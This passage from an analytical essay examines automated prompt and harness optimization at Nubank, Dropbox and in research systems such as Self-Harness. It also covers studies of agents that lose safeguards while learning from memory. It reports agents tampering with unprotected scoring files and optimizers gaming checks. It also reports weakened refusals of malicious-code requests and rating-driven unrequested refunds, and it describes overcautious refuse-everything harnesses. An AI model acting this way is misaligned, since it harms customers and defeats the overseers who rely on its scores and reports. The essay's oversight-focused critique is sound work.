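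The address judge began with a prompt of about 12 lines. With that prompt, the judge failed the agent in conversations where nobody needed a new card, and penalized it for not collecting an address that the customer had just confirmed was unchanged. After about 500 iterations, GEPA produced a prompt of about 80 lines. Under the new prompt, the judge first checks whether the customer needs a replacement, whether it is a physical card, and whether it is going to the address on file. The judge assesses how the agent asked for the address only after those checks. The prompt also specifies that an apartment number or a landmark counts as a further detail, while "residential" or "commercial" does not.

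Gupta and colleagues tested four of the five judges on labeled conversations that GEPA had not seen:

| What the judge checks | Always guessing the commoner label | Hand-written prompt | GEPA's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51.11% | 77.78% | 82.00% |
| Collection of the address | 77.78% | 68.88% | 88.89% |
| Check of delivery data | 56.62% | 58.07% | 73.01% |
| Conciseness | 51.11% | 74.00% | 76.89% |

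The address judge is a weaker warning about writing prompts by hand than they suggest. The hand-written prompt did worse than a judge that gives every conversation the same label, but it was deliberately brief, so it wasn't an expert's best attempt. A judge that always gives the same label is also useless for choosing between two versions of an agent, however often it is right. The bank had 90 labeled conversations for this question and held back 30% for the test, which is only 27. GEPA's prompt got 24 right, and always guessing the more common label would have got 21. Even if those 27 were a random sample, the true accuracy of GEPA's prompt could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 96%.

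The delivery-data result is more reliable because it comes from about 245 conversations, but that judge still disagreed with the analysts more than a quarter of the time. The judge may rank two versions correctly if its mistakes affect both equally, but it could rank them wrongly if a new version's style happens to trigger those mistakes or hide real failures.

The bank also used Cohen's kappa to measure how well different models' verdicts agreed when they were given the same prompt. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is how often two judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. On the question about reissuing cards, kappa for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini was 0 with the hand-written prompt, because the smaller model gave every conversation the same label. With GEPA's prompt, kappa was 0.745 for that pair and 0.950 for GPT-5 and o3. The higher agreement is good evidence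 that GEPA made the instructions clearer. It is much weaker evidence that the verdicts were right, because all seven models tested came from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes, and clear instructions can still contain a bad rule.

Experts can have real control through the labels they give, and Nubank's analysts probably did. Unlike the shoe shop's clerk, whose marks changed nothing, they helped to make the criterion. If they had thought "residential" was a useful detail, GEPA would probably have written a different rule, the judge would have passed different conversations, and the bank might have released a different agent. By the counterfactual test, the analysts directed part of the adaptation without writing any of the agent's prompt. Their influence also reached far beyond the conversations they labeled, because a judge can apply rules drawn from a few dozen labeled conversations to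 thousands of new ones.

But the labels record only the analysts' answers to the questions they were given. An analyst who thought the bank should compensate people for late cards could have written that in an explanation, but GEPA would have used the explanation only to predict a pass or a fail. Majority voting removes a lone dissenter's view from the label. The labels also become outdated, because a judge will keep applying last year's standard for a good address until someone labels new conversations. And GEPA had only 36 conversations from which to learn the address rule, so some of the finished prompt's 80 lines may go further than any analyst intended. The prompt is short enough that the analysts could read it and catch this.

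### What the live results show

The card-delivery agent's satisfaction score rose by 37 points and its self-service rate by 29, compared with an agent that could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to a person. Later variants had a step-by-step routine, tools for tracking deliveries, and eventually the ability to reissue cards. The bank did not test the same tools with and without GEPA's judges, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the optimizer, the experts' edits or the tools. Most of it could have come from the tools, since a customer who has lost a card will be happier with an agent that can send another, whatever prompt its judge uses.

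Gupta and colleagues also found that variants with fewer failures on the judges had higher satisfaction scores, and they conclude that offline scores predict success with customers. Here again, adding a tool could have improved both numbers. The bank had also used the judges to drop unpromising variants, so the correlation leaves out any that the judges wrongly rejected but customers would have liked.

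The two live measures usually trade off against each other, as Gupta and colleagues point out. A bank can raise its AI's satisfaction score by sending difficult cases and frustrated customers straight to people. One improvement to the card-delivery agent did something similar by detecting frustration and offering a transfer early. Nubank scores its AI and human agents separately, so such transfers remove likely complaints from the AI's score and may add them to the humans'. These transfers cannot explain the whole gain, because self-service rose as well, but they somewhat favor the AI in the comparison with human experts, whom the card-delivery agent trailed by 10 points. Someone at the bank also has to decide how many points of satisfaction are worth the cost of an extra transfer, because that can't be determined from either measure.

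*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank now tests new versions of its agents on simulated customers before any live trial. For the agent that manages cards, an LLM's verdict on whether the agent had transferred the customer to a person unnecessarily was the only criterion for deciding which versions went forward. This criterion doesn't count cases where the agent should have transferred the customer but didn't. A version that kept struggling customers away from staff could therefore do well in this screening, although the live trial might still expose the problem.

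The same study gives some reason to doubt that control lies in skilled prompt-writing. The rate of unnecessary transfers in simulated conversations rose after manual revision, from 22.4% to 34.0% for the first version and from 28.8% to 34.0% for another. The best version, at 16.0%, had a prompt revised with the help of simulated examples. The average time per version was 4.4 days, down from 21.2 for the older card-delivery agent.

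People still had to weigh trade-offs when the bank looked for a cheaper or faster model, because no candidate did best on every test. They chose an open-weight model from the Qwen family. It left fewer conversations incomplete than the existing model, but it failed an information-retrieval check 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. The team worked on its prompt before testing it with customers. In that live test, self-service rose by 8.82 points, with no detectable change in satisfaction.

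### Satisfaction and debt

A satisfaction score is a reasonable guide to whether an agent helped someone find their card, but a poor guide to whether it helped someone with debt. Nubank's debt agent simulates repayment plans of different lengths for customers who are behind on personal loans and helps them choose one. Its satisfaction score rose by 40 points, the largest gain of the five agents, but stayed 23.6 points below human experts' score. Its failures on the LLM judges fell by only 3.5 points. The judges and baselines differ between agents, so the numbers are hard to compare, but customers may have been responding to something the judges barely measured.

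Suppose a customer owes 5,000 reais at 3% interest a month. Paying it off over 12 months costs about 502 reais a month and 6,028 in total. Over 36 months the payment falls to about 229, but the total rises to about 8,245. A customer who chooses the 36-month plan may well leave the conversation happier, despite having agreed to pay some 2,200 reais more. That plan is right for someone who can't afford 502 reais a month, but the agent has harmed a customer who could have. A survey taken a few minutes later can't show which of these happened. The bank would have to find out whether the agent had shown the cheaper plan, and whether the customer was still paying six months later.

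Experiments on AI advice suggest that this worry has some basis. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants trusted an adviser with an extroverted personality more than a conscientious one, although the extroverted adviser gave worse advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people rated an AI's advice above a human's before deciding on a donation, but gave no differently from people who had received no advice. Neither experiment involved debt, but in both, people's ratings were a poor guide to the quality of the advice or its effect.

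The survey also misses people who don't answer it. In one of Nubank's live tests of the card-management agent, the self-service figure came from 27,800 observations and the satisfaction figure from about 2,000. People in serious financial trouble may be the least likely to answer.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has raised similar concerns about firms it regulates. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* (2026) reports that the regulator found weak links between operational metrics and what happened to customers. According to PwC, its examples of poor practice include relying too heavily on one kind of data, such as net promoter scores. Nubank's lending in Brazil raises the same problem, though the findings don't cover it. The problem also affects a growing number of borrowers, since Nubank's overdue loans rose slightly to 7.3% in the third quarter of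 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Nubank Profit Hits Record US$1.1 Billion* (2026).

Gupta and colleagues say that Nubank's agents make no unconstrained or irrevocable decisions about credit or debt, and that customers can contest a result. These safeguards limit the harm one conversation can do. They wouldn't reveal a steady drift toward plans that customers like and later regret, because each plan could be within the rules and few customers would know they had something to contest.

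### Who controls the changes

In the paper by Gupta and colleagues, people propose changes to the agents, while GEPA proposes changes to the judges. That division may already be weakening. On Nubank's engineering blog, Gupta and Braithwaite call humans "fundamentally bad at writing prompts for production". They want people to define the goal and label 50 to 100 conversations, and an optimizer to write the prompt.

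Dropbox already works similarly. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes how the company used human labels to improve its judges, then used the judges to optimize its chat agent's prompt with GEPA, replacing engineers' manual edits. The new process produced six candidate prompts in two weeks, compared with five manual changes in the previous month, and the prompt that Dropbox launched cut incomplete answers by 26%. The engineers kept some control over the wording by restricting most edits to small, targeted ones, but human labels now determine much of what the engineers' own edits used to determine. If software also refines the labels, people could lose that means of control unless they check what it changes.

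Several parties shaped the criterion at Nubank. The analysts decided what counts as a pass, but someone else may have chosen the questions, and the bank chose satisfaction and self-service as its measures of success. The decision to accept a new version is also split. In offline testing, a version goes forward if its scores hold up against the current one. Gupta and colleagues don't identify who then decides to expand it beyond 1% of traffic, or describe anyone holding back a version that had scored well. At OpenAI, favorable A/B results once outweighed the doubts of expert testers.

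The bank can easily reverse a change in the software because it keeps every version of every prompt part and starts with few customers. The effects are much harder to reverse for a borrower who has already signed up to a three-year plan.

The card-delivery team comes close to understanding its change well enough to answer for it. Its members could explain why GPT-5 had stopped looking up records and what their new instruction would do about it. To answer for a change to the debt agent, someone would also need to know how borrowers fared after the conversation ended, which the judges and the survey can't measure.

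## Self-Harness: a model that rewrites its own configuration

The optimistic argument relies on people for judgment about goals, context and failures. At Nubank, an optimizer rewrote the judges' prompts, but people still worked out why the agents failed and revised the agents' own prompts. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) gives both jobs to the model. A frozen model reviews its own failures and rewrites the harness it runs in, and software keeps the changes that raise the model's score. Engineers don't have to read the logs or write or approve the edits.

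Researchers automated harness design in stages. Early prompt search methods, such as OPRO, gave a language model earlier prompts with their scores and had it write a better one. DSPy tuned the prompts in whole chains of model calls against a metric, and GEPA, which Nubank used, added written feedback on failures. Other systems searched over programs as well as prompts. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) then let a coding agent, Claude Code, rewrite the entire harness around another model. The agent could open the code, scores and logs of every earlier version, and in one experiment it read a median of 82 files per round. In Self-Harness, the model that does the tasks also edits the harness.

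### From failed runs to a new harness

Zhang and colleagues split a fixed set of tasks into *held-in* and *held-out* tasks. The model learns what went wrong on the held-in tasks but never sees its runs on the held-out tasks, which are used only to test its edits to the harness. At the start of each round, the model attempts the tasks under the current harness, and the benchmark's own checking program marks each attempt pass or fail.

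Software then labels each held-in failure with what the checker rejected, how the agent's behavior contributed, and the general habit behind that behavior. Failures with identical labels form a group. For example, two runs that both timed out go into different groups if one kept repeating a broken command and the other was waiting for a huge download, because they need different repairs.

The same model, still running under the current harness, receives these groups, starting with the most common and most fixable. It also gets a list of the parts it may edit, a record of behavior worth preserving, and a summary of earlier attempts. It proposes several different edits. Each must address one kind of failure, change as little as possible, and come with a note on its expected effect and risks.

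In one task, MiniMax M2.5, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, had to count the tokens in a dataset and save the answer to a file. It kept exploring the dataset and never wrote the file. In one edit to its instructions, the model directed itself to identify the required output at the start, create a first version as early as possible, and improve it from there. With the edited harness, it wrote the file and read it back before stopping.

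Each edit gets its own trial on both sets of tasks. Let P_in(h) and P_out(h) be the number of successful held-in and held-out attempts with harness h. An edit that turns h into h′ passes if

P_in(h′) ≥ P_in(h) and P_out(h′) ≥ P_out(h), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

An edit that gains ten held-in successes but loses one held-out success therefore fails, even though it raises the total. The software merges the edits that pass, and the next round starts from the merged harness. The published algorithm does not compare the merged harness with the previous one before adopting it, so two edits that each help alone could conflict and lower the baseline for the next round. Zhang and colleagues report that no promoted harness did worse on either set.

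### How a harmful edit can pass

Suppose the shoe shop runs this loop on its returns assistant. The shop has 60 stored cases, 40 held-in and 20 held-out, and runs each one twice. An attempt passes if the assistant creates the correct return label within eight steps. The system prompt requires the assistant to describe what it is about to do and wait for the customer to agree. Some attempts fail because the simulated customer rambles and the eight steps run out before the assistant creates a label.

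These failures form the largest group, and the model proposes a new instruction to issue the label and refund as soon as the order qualifies. Held-in successes rise from 44 to 53 of 80, and held-out successes from 21 to 23 of 40, so the edit passes.

But in every stored case, the customer wants to return the shoes for a refund. A week later, a customer writes that her boots are too tight, hoping to exchange them for a half size up. The assistant refunds her without asking, and by the time she objects, the shop has sold its last pair in the larger size. The old instruction to ask first would have prevented this, but it made no difference to the result in any stored case, so removing it added no failures to the evaluator's count. To block the edit, someone would have had to include cases where asking matters, or count unapproved refunds as failures, before the loop began.

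Some real edits push in the same direction. The final Terminal-Bench harness for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, includes an instruction to take no more than three exploratory steps in a row without changing something or reaching a conclusion. That is reasonable in a sealed test environment, where an unwanted change harms nobody. In Meta-Harness, the coding agent noticed that agents were spending 15 to 40 extra steps rechecking finished work, so it removed the step that made them confirm they were done. The pass rate was 57.8%, compared with 64.4% for the starting harness, and the change was not kept. The coding agent attributed the drop to another edit it had made at the same time. If the score had risen, the removal would probably have been kept. Researchers have measured losses of safeguards in agents that learn from experience.

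A narrow measure can also make an agent too cautious. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) points out that a harness scored only on resisting attacks can appear safe by refusing everything. An LLM judge's score may also depend on wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an edit that raised a judge's score through vocabulary alone, without making the agent more precise at identifying defects.

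### How large the gains are

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of jobs at a computer's command line, SWE-bench Verified of bugs to fix in real software, and AppWorld of errands in simulated apps. All nine pairs improved on both held-in and held-out tasks. These are the held-out pass rates before and after:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
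|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

Some of the changes are useful. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to request money from people who had not yet paid. With the starting harness, MiniMax M2.5 requested money from all seven participants. With the harness it had revised, it read every page of transactions, found that four had paid, and requested money only from the other three.

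The size of the gains is much less certain, because the held-out tasks also helped decide which edits to keep. The rule rejects any edit that lowers the score on those tasks, so a final harness that did worse on them would have been surprising. The samples are also small. The Terminal-Bench percentages are consistent with 21 held-out tasks tried twice each, so MiniMax's rise of 21.4 points would be nine more successes in 42 attempts. GLM-5's gain on the held-out SWE-bench tasks is one more success in 66.

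An edit can also pass by luck. An edit with no effect is about as likely to raise each count as to lower it on a rerun. If the two sets vary independently, such an edit will pass about a quarter to a third of the time.

The starting harness also left plenty of room for improvement. It had a system prompt of a few sentences and default tools for handling files and running commands, and its control for stopping endless loops was switched off. An engineer might soon have added an instruction like "save your answer early". Zhang and colleagues compare each final harness only with its own starting point, so their results don't show that the model edits better than an engineer would.

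Lee and colleagues did compare Meta-Harness with hand-built harnesses. With Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, their harness passed 76.4% of tasks, and the best hand-built harness they had started from passed 74.7%. Another hand-built harness, ForgeCode, had a reported score of 81.8%, but they could not reproduce it from the public code. Their search and final score used the same 89 tasks, so the 76.4% may somewhat overstate how well their harness performs.

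Two other studies tested the final harness on tasks that hadn't been used to develop or select it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, Agentic Harness Engineering. The method learned from 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the researchers used 10 more to choose the best harness, then tested it on the remaining 34. The average pass rate across three models was 63.2% both before and after, although the starting harness was again minimal. In *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used their test set only once, after choosing a harness, and found gains of 9.0 to 10.0 points on three benchmarks. Automatic editing can therefore improve a harness, but a higher score on tasks that helped select the edits isn't enough to show that it did.

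Wang and colleagues also tried revising the harness without test results, leaving the model to judge its own work. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. On average, letting a model make five attempts and choose the best one achieved a pass rate of 72.3%, compared with 67.4% for revising the harness. Without an outside evaluator, the model apparently diagnosed its own failures too poorly to guide its edits.

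The gains were large on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that give constant feedback. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could revise its harness while playing and 43.3 when it could revise only its play. The method seems to work best where success is easy to measure and the existing harness has a lot to fix, so its results on Terminal-Bench are weak evidence of how it would do with customers.

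### More reliable or more capable?

A higher pass rate can mean that a model succeeds more often at tasks it could already do, or that it succeeds at new ones. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) calls the first *elicitation* and the second *expansion*. The study tested Meta-Harness, not Self-Harness, but both methods improve a frozen model by changing the harness around it.

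They ran each task many times and estimated *pass@k*, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If a task has c successes in n attempts, its estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging over tasks gives pass@k. Elicitation raises pass@1, while expansion should still be visible when k is large.

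On LawBench, where a model predicts criminal charges from descriptions of cases, the new harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1, its success rate on a single attempt, by about 25 points. Before the change, the model could already solve 53 of the 100 cases at least once in 64 attempts. With the new harness, it still solved 49 of those, failed on the other four and solved seven new ones. The 49 cases accounted for 21 of the 25 points, so most of the gain came from eliciting ability the model already had. With its new harness, the small model beat the larger GPT-OSS-120B with a basic harness by 16 points on pass@1, but over 64 attempts it solved 56 cases and the larger model solved 60.

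Optimizing the harness somewhat expanded what the model could solve where the harness could reach new information. One question required the model to find out who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched for reworded versions of the question and never found the producer's page in 128 attempts. The optimized harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. On hard questions of this kind, though, the harness added little. The original solved 70.7% at least once in 128 attempts. The two optimized versions solved 70.7% and 73.2%, and a larger model solved 78.0%. Focusing the search on hard questions made success more frequent but did not raise the share solved at least once above 73.2%.

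These limits do little to protect the engineer's role. Much of an engineer's work on prompts aims to make a model do reliably what it already does sometimes, which matters because the shop's customer gets only one attempt. An optimizer that only elicits existing abilities could still take over that work. It would leave people to decide what to do when a task is beyond the model, such as whether to pay for a larger one or send the customer to staff.

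Kim and colleagues also found a problem with AppWorld's scoring. The official checker can fail an agent that does an errand correctly but adds an answer nobody requested. Under that rule, GPT-OSS-120B ranked below the smaller GPT-OSS model, so they changed the scoring. GLM-5's gain on AppWorld, the largest in points in the Self-Harness study, came with a new instruction about when to leave out an answer. Its revised harness also made it read every page of records before changing any, which is a real improvement, but nobody has separated the effects of the two changes.

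### Where the edits fail to carry over

An edit that works on one benchmark may depend on features of that benchmark. Kim and colleagues tested their optimized harness on three new datasets, including one of questions from bank customers. The harness chose its instructions by counting the possible labels. Because the bank dataset had many, it used instructions suited to criminal cases, which can involve several charges. It gave two labels to the message "I need a new card and I live in the United States" when the task allowed one. Anyone who read the code with the bank's task in mind could have spotted this problem. On all three datasets, the optimized harness solved fewer examples in 64 attempts than the original did.

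Held-out tasks come from the same benchmark, so they often fail to catch such habits. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the formatting of coding tasks and the order of fields in tool output without changing the tasks. One optimizer's gain fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points. A method designed to resist such shortcuts kept 10.48 of its 11.43 points, so the problem is not inevitable. But the test used only 21 tasks, and the researchers still had to specify which changes left a task the same.

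Open-ended editing also does worse when the work isn't coding. Getting better at coding makes an agent better at editing its own harness, but getting better at planning trips or filling shopping carts doesn't. *HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan et al., 2026) found that 41.8% of one system's edits for shopping tasks repeated earlier edits, and 64.2% left the main kind of error in place. After 4,000 trial plans, that system still got 50.8% of carts entirely right, the same as at the start. The paper's own system kept a record of past edits, aimed new ones at the most common errors, and got 66.7% of carts entirely right. People made this improvement by changing how the software searched, while the software still wrote the edits.

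### What people decide, and when

Before the first round, Zhang and colleagues chose the models, the tasks, which parts of the harness the model could edit, how often to repeat each attempt, and the acceptance rule. They dropped 25 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks because those tasks needed images or unreliable websites. They took the evaluators from the benchmarks, so other people had already decided what counted as success.

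Lee and colleagues advise users of Meta-Harness to start with a simple harness and a set of tasks that are hard for it. Users must also write instructions for the coding agent, and improving these mattered more than running a longer search. They should specify what is forbidden and what to optimize, but leave the diagnosis to the agent. People therefore set the goal and the limits, and software then does most of the work that engineers used to do.

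Somebody must also keep the editor away from the evaluator. When *Harmony Harness* (2026) deliberately left the scoring files unprotected, the agent targeted them and the reported scores became meaningless. *Evo-Bench* (2026) confined its editor to a sandbox with limited write access and opened the held-out tasks only after the harness was final. However, protecting the scores doesn't guarantee sound edits. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) found edits in real runs that raised scores without improving ability or that breached duties such as authorization, and these edits often persisted in the best agent's history.

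With Self-Harness, engineers no longer read the logs, diagnose failures, write edits or approve each one. They now have to decide at the start what counts as success, which cases represent real use, what the model may change, and what it may not make worse. Engineers can still direct the adaptation by making these decisions themselves, but they give up that control if they adopt someone else's benchmark and deploy whatever passes.

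Deciding everything in advance is hard because people often learn what to measure by reading failures. The shop discovered that its 30-day rule was wrong for faulty boots only because a support worker read old conversations. An evaluator built on the written policy would have marked that refusal as a pass, so it would never have appeared among the failures the model analyzes. A firm that uses Self-Harness to save its staff from reading logs may therefore lose its way of finding out that the evaluator is wrong. It could have some staff keep reading a sample of conversations, including ones marked as passes, and revise the tests between runs.

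An edit need not be difficult to understand or reverse. The software records every accepted and rejected edit, and Qwen3.5's final Terminal-Bench harness contains only four, which an engineer could read in a few minutes. But the method doesn't require anyone to read them, and the same model writes both the edit and the note on its risks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need stronger gates than a check that the pass rate hasn't fallen.

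Reading every change may soon be impractical. In *Turbo Harness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a separate patch to the harness for each task, just before another model attempts it. On one set of software bugs, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate from 50.7% to 64.0%. If the shoe shop worked this way, each customer would get a slightly different assistant. An engineer could approve the model that writes the patches and check a sample of them, but could not approve each configuration before a customer used it.

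## Agents that learn from experience and lose safeguards

An agent can change its own configuration by keeping notes. After each task, it records what it did and how well that worked, and software shows the model the relevant notes when a similar task comes up. Self-Harness tests each edit before adopting it, although its acceptance rule doesn't cover anything the tests don't measure. Many agents with a memory have no such step, so a note takes effect as soon as the agent has written it.

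*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied how learning from experience affects an agent's safeguards, such as its refusal to write malicious software. The safeguards weakened both in experiments that retrained the model and in those that kept its weights fixed and changed the agent's memory, tools or workflow.

### How coding practice weakened refusals

One agent, running on the large open-weight coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing bugs in real software and wrote strategies based on what had worked. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with the strategies in its prompt. Before the practice, the model had refused 99.4% of these requests and carried out 0.6% successfully. Afterwards, it refused 54.4%, carried out 20.6% successfully, and neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter.

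The practice also raised the agent's success rate on a set of 50 programming tasks from 46% to 60%. An engineer who watched only that number would have seen a clear improvement.

The notes came from ordinary programming work, so it is not obvious why they would weaken refusals. It may be because they all describe how to get a task done and none describes declining one. The extra text may also have distracted the model, since the prompt with the notes was much longer than the one without. The longer prompt also told the agent to use the strategies.

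In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility with different agents, which had learned from harmless web and household tasks. They replaced the agents' stored notes with extra instructions of the same length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17% of harmful browser tasks before learning, 22% with its notes and 17% with the extra instructions. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 48%, 64% and 49%. The content of the notes therefore seems to matter much more than their length. Retrieving more notes at a time also made GPT-4o less safe, although each note was harmless.

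### How a record of ratings produces unwanted refunds

Shao and colleagues also built 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent received a record of past actions with their user ratings, followed by a new request. The prompt defined success as a high satisfaction score. In one case, a customer asked, "What is your exchange policy?" Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's most recent order. Its stated reason was that refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and policy explanations only 2%.

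A record like this is misleading because it links ratings to actions but leaves out the circumstances. Suppose the shoe shop's assistant has issued 200 refunds and received top marks for 190 of them. It has also explained the returns policy 100 times, mostly to people it was turning down, and received top marks for 20 of those explanations. A new customer asks whether he can swap brown boots for black ones. The assistant refunds him because refunds have earned top marks 95% of the time and explanations only 20%. But the 20% reflects the ratings of customers who were mostly getting bad news, while this customer would have been happy with an answer.

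Sorting the ratings by type of request would fix that mistake but not a deeper problem. The ratings don't include what a refund costs the shop, and they may miss the people who were served worst. In the medical cases, patients had given terrible ratings after going to hospital for what turned out to be trapped gas or a panic attack. A patient the agent wrongly reassured might be too ill to leave a rating. Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice to a person with a gunshot wound was to rest and breathe steadily, because reassurance had a 99% rating in the record and emergency visits had 1%.

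None of the seven models tested did anything like this without the record. With it, they differed a great deal. These are the unsafe responses, out of ten cases in each field, that an LLM judge counted for three of the models in one of three runs:

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

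Human reviewers disagreed with the judge on at most two cases per model. The paper's text gives a rate above 60% for all three models, but GPT-5's 14 cases out of 40 are only 35%. Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes trigger a model's safety training. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 explicitly overrode the record and sent the gunshot victim to hospital. But the explanation fits finance better than medicine. Across all seven models, 22 of 70 finance responses were unsafe, compared with 50 of 70 in medicine and 56 of 70 in sales.

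The researchers wrote these records by hand and made the temptation strong. In one record, an earlier agent scored 99 out of 100 after refunding someone who had only asked about the return policy. Gemini cited that example when it issued its own refund. The cases are good evidence that models will follow a bad record, but we can learn little from them about how often real customers would produce one.

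A simulation in which the agent's memory built up by itself partly answers this. Qwen2.5-72B played both the customer and the service agent for 100 rounds. The agent's answers to ten test questions were about as safe as before until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This was a single simulation, and the simulated customers who rated the agent may not have behaved like real ones. The published prompt for the rater describes a drone buyer who gives high scores only if the agent lies about the product.

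### Safer parts, less safe whole

Agents can also store tools they have written. In one case that Shao and colleagues describe, an agent wrote a tool that made two folders identical. When a user later asked it to update one settings file on a live system, it planned to use the same tool, which would have deleted every other file in the folder. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the agent handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. Shao and colleagues did not compare these results with those of agents that started afresh, so reuse may not have caused some of the failures.

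The workflow experiment compared results before and after using AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to arrange a model's steps. AFlow began with a single step that wrote code, tried changes for 20 rounds, and scored them on programming problems. The best arrangement had Qwen2.5-72B write three solutions and then choose among them. Accuracy on the problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. The refusal rate on malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of those requests it carried out rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

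In an example the researchers examined, the new workflow's choosing step selected the most complete solution, which was also the most harmful, even though nothing in the workflow looks dangerous. Choosing among several attempts can also remove refusals. If each of three attempts independently refused 36.3% of the time, all three would refuse only 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of the time. Attempts at the same request tend to agree, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it shows how a workflow could lose most of its refusals without any single attempt becoming less likely to refuse.

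Prompt optimizers can satisfy a criterion in ways its author didn't intend. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) had optimizers rewrite 148 prompts for writing tasks with rules that software could check. One rule called for at least 50 sentences, and an optimizer called TextGrad changed it to exactly 65. An LLM judge flagged restrictions like this, which go beyond the rules to make passing more likely, in 85.8% of TextGrad's prompts, 37.2% of those from the team's own optimizer, PrefPO, and 31% when PrefPO was told to change as little as possible. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts.

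"Gaming" is a harsh word for some of this, since a careful writer with a limit of 300 words might also aim for 280. The team also relied on one LLM judge without checking it against people, and did not test for this behavior in GEPA, the optimizer that Nubank and Dropbox use. Still, a margin that helps replies pass the check can hurt the customer. If the shop's evaluator requires replies under 100 words, an optimizer might demand 40, and a customer who asks two questions would get only one answer. An engineer who spotted such a restriction could remove it, but it may be hard to spot because TextGrad's prompts were on average almost 15 times as long as the originals.

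### Newer models and partial fixes

The models in the 2025 experiments are now old, but later work has found the same pattern. In the main comparison by Zhao and colleagues, seven models carried out more harmful tasks after learning on all three benchmarks. Some of that increase came from greater competence. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe responses, depending on the model, arose mainly because stored examples helped the model format its output correctly. The model had previously tried and failed at those tasks rather than refusing them.

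*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna as personal assistants that could revise their own instructions, memory or tools. One assistant wrote a tool that hid private details only if the user asked, though it should have hidden them by default. The assistants that learned completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for identical assistants that did not learn. However, the learning assistants failed on safety in 316 of 720 tests, while the others never did.

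That contrast exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had searched for tests that the learning assistant would fail and the other would pass. Across all the tests they tried during the search, the learning assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the others failed 833 (24%). The search also skewed these totals toward failures by the learning assistants, so the true gap may be smaller. Learning doesn't explain every failure either, since assistants that learned nothing still failed about a quarter of the time.

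Simple fixes help only partly. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as reference only and decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%, and its programming score did not change. A similar instruction cut unsafe responses in the ratings cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. In the workflow, telling the step that chooses a solution to avoid harmful ones reduced the share of malicious requests it carried out only from 83.1% to 77.5%. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals limited the damage but also made agents refuse harmless tasks.

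Das and colleagues used software to check Kimi K2.5's written reasoning and stop responses that looked dangerous. It caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when the fault was inside a tool, because the reasoning could look harmless even when the tool caused harm.

### Who chose the direction

A frozen model with a memory can adapt for months without anyone proposing or approving a change. The optimistic argument's premise, that a frozen model does not adapt itself, is true only of the model alone. Customers' ratings would push the shoe shop's assistant toward giving unrequested refunds even if nobody at the shop wanted that. An engineer's disapproval would make no difference unless the engineer stepped in, so by the counterfactual test, nobody directs those changes.

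Someone still chose to turn the memory on and have it record ratings. Engineers can be held responsible for that choice, much as drunk drivers are for the decision to drink, provided they could have known where it might lead. In early 2025, few would have guessed that practice at fixing bugs could weaken a model's refusals. Researchers have since published this finding, so engineers can less easily claim they didn't know.

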